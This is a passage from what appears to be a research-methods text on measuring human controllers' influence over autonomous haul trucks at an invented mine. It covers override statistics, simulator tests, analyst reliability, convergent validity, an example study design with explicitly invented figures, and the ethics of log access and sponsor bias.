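Researchers can learn little from one case about how well operators handle situations that warrant an override. To estimate how often controllers override when they should, to within about 10 percentage points, a researcher might need 96 such cases. If one decision in 10,000 warrants an override, that means logging 960,000 decisions, which would take almost 27 years at one control desk handling 3,000 a month. Pooling the logs of ten mines would cut this to under three years, but only if the mines had similar software and hazards.

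If a controller accepts a bad recommendation and no accident follows, the log entry looks like any other agreement. A low override rate over 3,000 decisions is therefore consistent with a controller who would catch every serious error or one who would catch none. To find these mistakes, someone has to review a sample of accepted recommendations. Interviews about memorable incidents can uncover rare events, but not how often they occur.

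### What a simulator can add

In a simulator, the researcher can wash out the edge of a haul road, hide the damage from the simulated sensors, and see who stops the trucks. Because the researcher knows the right answer, each run counts as a test, and 40 runs can provide more such cases than years of operation. The runs measure controllers' practical ability to act and their decision influence under test conditions.

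Frequent hazards are easier to notice than rare ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for particular objects missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A simulator session with a hazard in every tenth alert will probably make controllers look more vigilant than they are at work, where hazards are rarer.

The lack of real danger can have the opposite effect. Noort and colleagues report that earlier research, much of it using imagined or simulated scenarios, found that people raised only about 44% of their safety concerns. They argue that real hazards may provoke stronger reactions than simulated ones. They also cite evidence that effects found in controlled settings can differ in size or direction in the field. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to simulator results.

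A more realistic test would hide one hazard in a four-hour session of ordinary work. This requires more controllers, because each can face only a few hazards before starting to expect them. The researcher can also compare how quickly controllers respond to routine alerts in the simulator and at the mine. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the simulator. Similar times would be encouraging, but they would not prove that controllers behave the same way in rare emergencies at the mine as they do in the simulator.

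### How consistent are the analysts?

Researchers also introduce errors when they interpret their data. EAST and cognitive work analysis are "systems" methods, which model how people, technology and organisations affect one another. Salmon and colleagues report that there is little evidence that such methods are reliable or valid, and that the first formal tests gave poor or moderate results. Good tests take a lot of time, and the data from one recent test took more than six months to analyse.

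The seven co-authors disagreed about how much this matters. Stanton argued that other professions have little reason to take the field seriously if it can't show that its methods are reliable and valid. Read thought that methods for understanding a complex system should not have to meet the same standard as methods for measuring something, such as workload. Salmon considered validity essential but was less concerned about reliability. A frontline worker and a regulator may produce very different analyses of the same system, and combining them gives a more complete analysis.

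Salmon's argument works well for a list of hazards or undocumented decisions. But a finding that controllers influenced 28% of route changes is a measurement, and if one analyst would have reported 10% and another 50%, at least one of them is wrong.

A newer test suggests that inconsistency is still a serious problem. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety and human-factors practitioners used three methods to analyse the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, then repeated the analyses four weeks later. The researchers gave them the contributory factors, so they only had to place them within the system and then link or classify them.

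One measure was the hit rate, the share of answers in one analysis that also appeared in another. The researchers considered 0.80 acceptable.

| Method | Hit rate against the same analyst's earlier work (average) | Hit rate between different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| AcciNet | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The researchers measured overall reliability with a correlation that also accounts for false alarms and for options that both analyses rejected, where 1 means perfect agreement. When they compared each analyst's work with their own earlier work, the average correlation for each of the three methods was between 0.47 and 0.49. Between different analysts, the median was 0.49 for STAMP-CAST, significantly higher than for AcciNet (0.34) or AcciMap (0.31).

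The practitioners were least consistent when they used AcciMap to draw links between factors. The average hit rate was 0.36 when their links were compared with their own earlier ones, and the median hit rate between analysts was 0.27. This is troubling for research on influence, because deciding which factor affected another resembles deciding whose action changed a decision. Most of the practitioners had little experience with the methods and only an hour for each analysis, so experienced analysts with more time might be more consistent.

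Pooling several people's analyses may help. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' risk assessments with one by experts. Individuals did poorly, but the pooled results were significantly better, and some apparent false alarms may have been genuine risks. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns against this approach because pooling unreliable analyses also collects more of their mistakes. At the mine, pooling would suit the search for undocumented decisions, because an extra entry takes little effort to check. However, two analysts should independently reach the same conclusion before the study credits a controller with changing a route.

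### Why two self-reports can agree and both be wrong

Researchers often check a measure by comparing it with another measure of the same thing, and agreement between the two is evidence of convergent validity. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who set out this approach in 1959, stressed that the measures should use different methods, because similar methods may share the same error.

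For example, a questionnaire and an interview may both depend on how confident a controller is. Suppose actual influence accounts for 1 unit of the variance in each measure, confidence for 2 and random error for 1. The measures share 3 of their 4 units of variance, so their correlation is 0.75. If neither measure reflected actual influence, the correlation would still be 2/3, or 0.67. A decision record unaffected by confidence, with 1 unit each of actual influence and random error, would have a correlation of only 1/√(4 × 2), or 0.35, with either of the original self-reports.

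Measures taken from the same record can also share its errors. An override rate and a ResQu score from the same log will both leave out hazards that never produced an alert. Analysts who use the same method may also agree for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* summarises an earlier comparison of analyses of South Korea's Sewol ferry disaster. Analysts using the same method shared 38% or 65% of the causes they identified, depending on the method, while the overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%.

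Convergent validity applies only to measures of the same thing. Coded documents measure formal authority, while decision records measure decision influence, so the two need not agree. A difference between them may be what the study is designed to detect.

### A combined study of the haul-truck workplace

A study of the invented mine could have five parts. The order matters, since each part can affect the answers in the next.

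1. **Coded documents.** Two coders establish the formal authority for each type of decision before anyone looks at the logs.
2. **Ratings.** All 14 controllers privately rate their influence over each type of decision, because a question about influence in general would be too vague. They do this before the workshops, where they might settle on a shared answer.
3. **Operator workshops.** Controllers from every shift meet without managers to identify undocumented decisions. The researchers also trace earlier design proposals and ask each controller privately about changes they wanted but never proposed.
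4. **Observation and decision records.** For twelve weeks, researchers collect the logs and watch a random sample of shifts. The observers do not know the ratings.
5. **Simulator tests.** Controllers face a few hazards that the trucks' sensors miss.

The records should include evidence of what would have happened without the controllers. For stops, the researchers check whether the truck was already braking when the command arrived, and engineers replay the other cases to see whether it would have stopped anyway. For a random sample of routes, the superintendent writes down a plan before hearing the controller's suggestion.

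The results might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Decision | Formal authority | Average rating (1–5) | What the records show | What observation and workshops add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a truck | May stop any truck | 4.6 | 9 of 120 stop commands changed what the truck did | Controllers rarely know whether a truck is already braking |
| Choosing a route | No right to approve; documents silent on advice | 2.1 | Controllers changed about 28% of 400 routes | Some "inspections" in the log are really redirections |
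| Restarting a truck | May restart once a field supervisor confirms that the road is clear | 2.4 | Controllers delayed 6 of 150 restarts that the supervisor had cleared | Controllers usually restart the truck at once |
| Setting alert thresholds | May propose a change | 1.3 | The company adopted none of 4 proposals | 11 controllers wanted changes they had never proposed |

The first three rows of records concern decision influence, and the last concerns design influence. The route figure required several methods. The log contained 110 controller suggestions that the superintendent adopted. The superintendent had already planned the same change in 10 of 40 sampled cases, so about a quarter of the 110 would probably have happened anyway, which leaves about 82. Observers then found that the controllers had caused another 30 changes by marking roads "under inspection", bringing the total to about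 112 of 400, or 28%.

### When the measures disagree

Before treating a disagreement between measures as a finding, the researcher should check whether they cover the same decisions, period and kind of influence. Writing down beforehand what each likely pattern of results would mean also helps. Otherwise, it is tempting to trust whichever measure gives the more interesting result.

The controllers rate their influence over stopping very highly, but only 7.5% of their 120 stop commands made a difference. With so few commands, the true share could plausibly be from 4% to 14%. The controllers may not realise how often the truck has already started to brake. They may also be thinking of rare emergencies, which twelve weeks of records could easily miss. If they stopped the truck in 17 of 40 simulator runs with a hidden hazard, they could prevent some accidents that the trucks could not, although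 they failed in most runs. The researcher should report both figures, because they describe different situations.

For routes, the disagreement goes the other way. The controllers rate their influence at only 2.1, yet they changed more than a quarter of the routes. Some may be hiding the inspection workaround, and others may have thought the question was about who approves a route. The researcher can ask a few of them how they understood it. If most answer "the superintendent has the final say", the question was measuring their beliefs about formal authority, and its wording needs to change.

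The low ratings for restarts fit the records and the observers' notes, which is fairly convincing because the evidence comes from different kinds of source. The measures also agree that the controllers have little influence over alert thresholds. But without the private answers, a manager might conclude from the four proposals that the controllers were mostly content with the settings.

A single average score would hide most of this. The mine could raise the score by giving controllers more say over routes without letting them change the thresholds.

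### Logs, reprisals and the sponsor

The mining company or its software vendor usually controls the logs. Before the study begins, researchers need a written agreement that covers the raw records, including exact timings, the software version and alerts that controllers opened without sending a command. A company summary of "human interventions" would already reflect someone's judgement about what counts as one. The agreement should also let the researchers publish the results whether or not the company likes them.

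Operators take a greater risk than the company does. The study could reveal that a particular controller marks roads as "under inspection" when nobody is inspecting them. Removing names gives little protection when only 14 people do the job, because a shift time may be enough to identify someone. The researchers should not share individual results with the company, and they should combine small groups in the published results. The company should agree in writing not to use study data for discipline. Researchers also have to tell participants about any exceptions, such as an immediate danger to life or a legal demand from an accident investigator.

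Even anonymous results can harm the people who provided them. If the company learns about the inspection workaround and blocks it, the controllers lose some of their influence over routes. The researchers could discuss this risk with the controllers before reporting the workaround, and explain to the company what problem it solves. But they should not protect the workaround by concealing a serious hazard, such as a false inspection record that could mislead someone who relies on it.

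Whoever commissions the study may prefer a particular answer. A mining company might want evidence that people remain in control, a vendor that its trucks need little help, and a union that its members' skills are indispensable. Publishing the study plan in advance and setting up a steering group with operators and an independent chair can each make it harder for one party to shape the result.

The choice of method can bias a study's result even when nobody intends it to. Bachrach and Baratz observed that sociologists consistently found power in American cities to be concentrated, while political scientists consistently found it to be widely spread. They attributed the difference to each group's assumptions and methods. At the mine, a sponsor could produce a flattering result by leaving alert thresholds off the list of decisions. The researchers should draw up that list with the operators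 and publish any items the sponsor asks them to remove.
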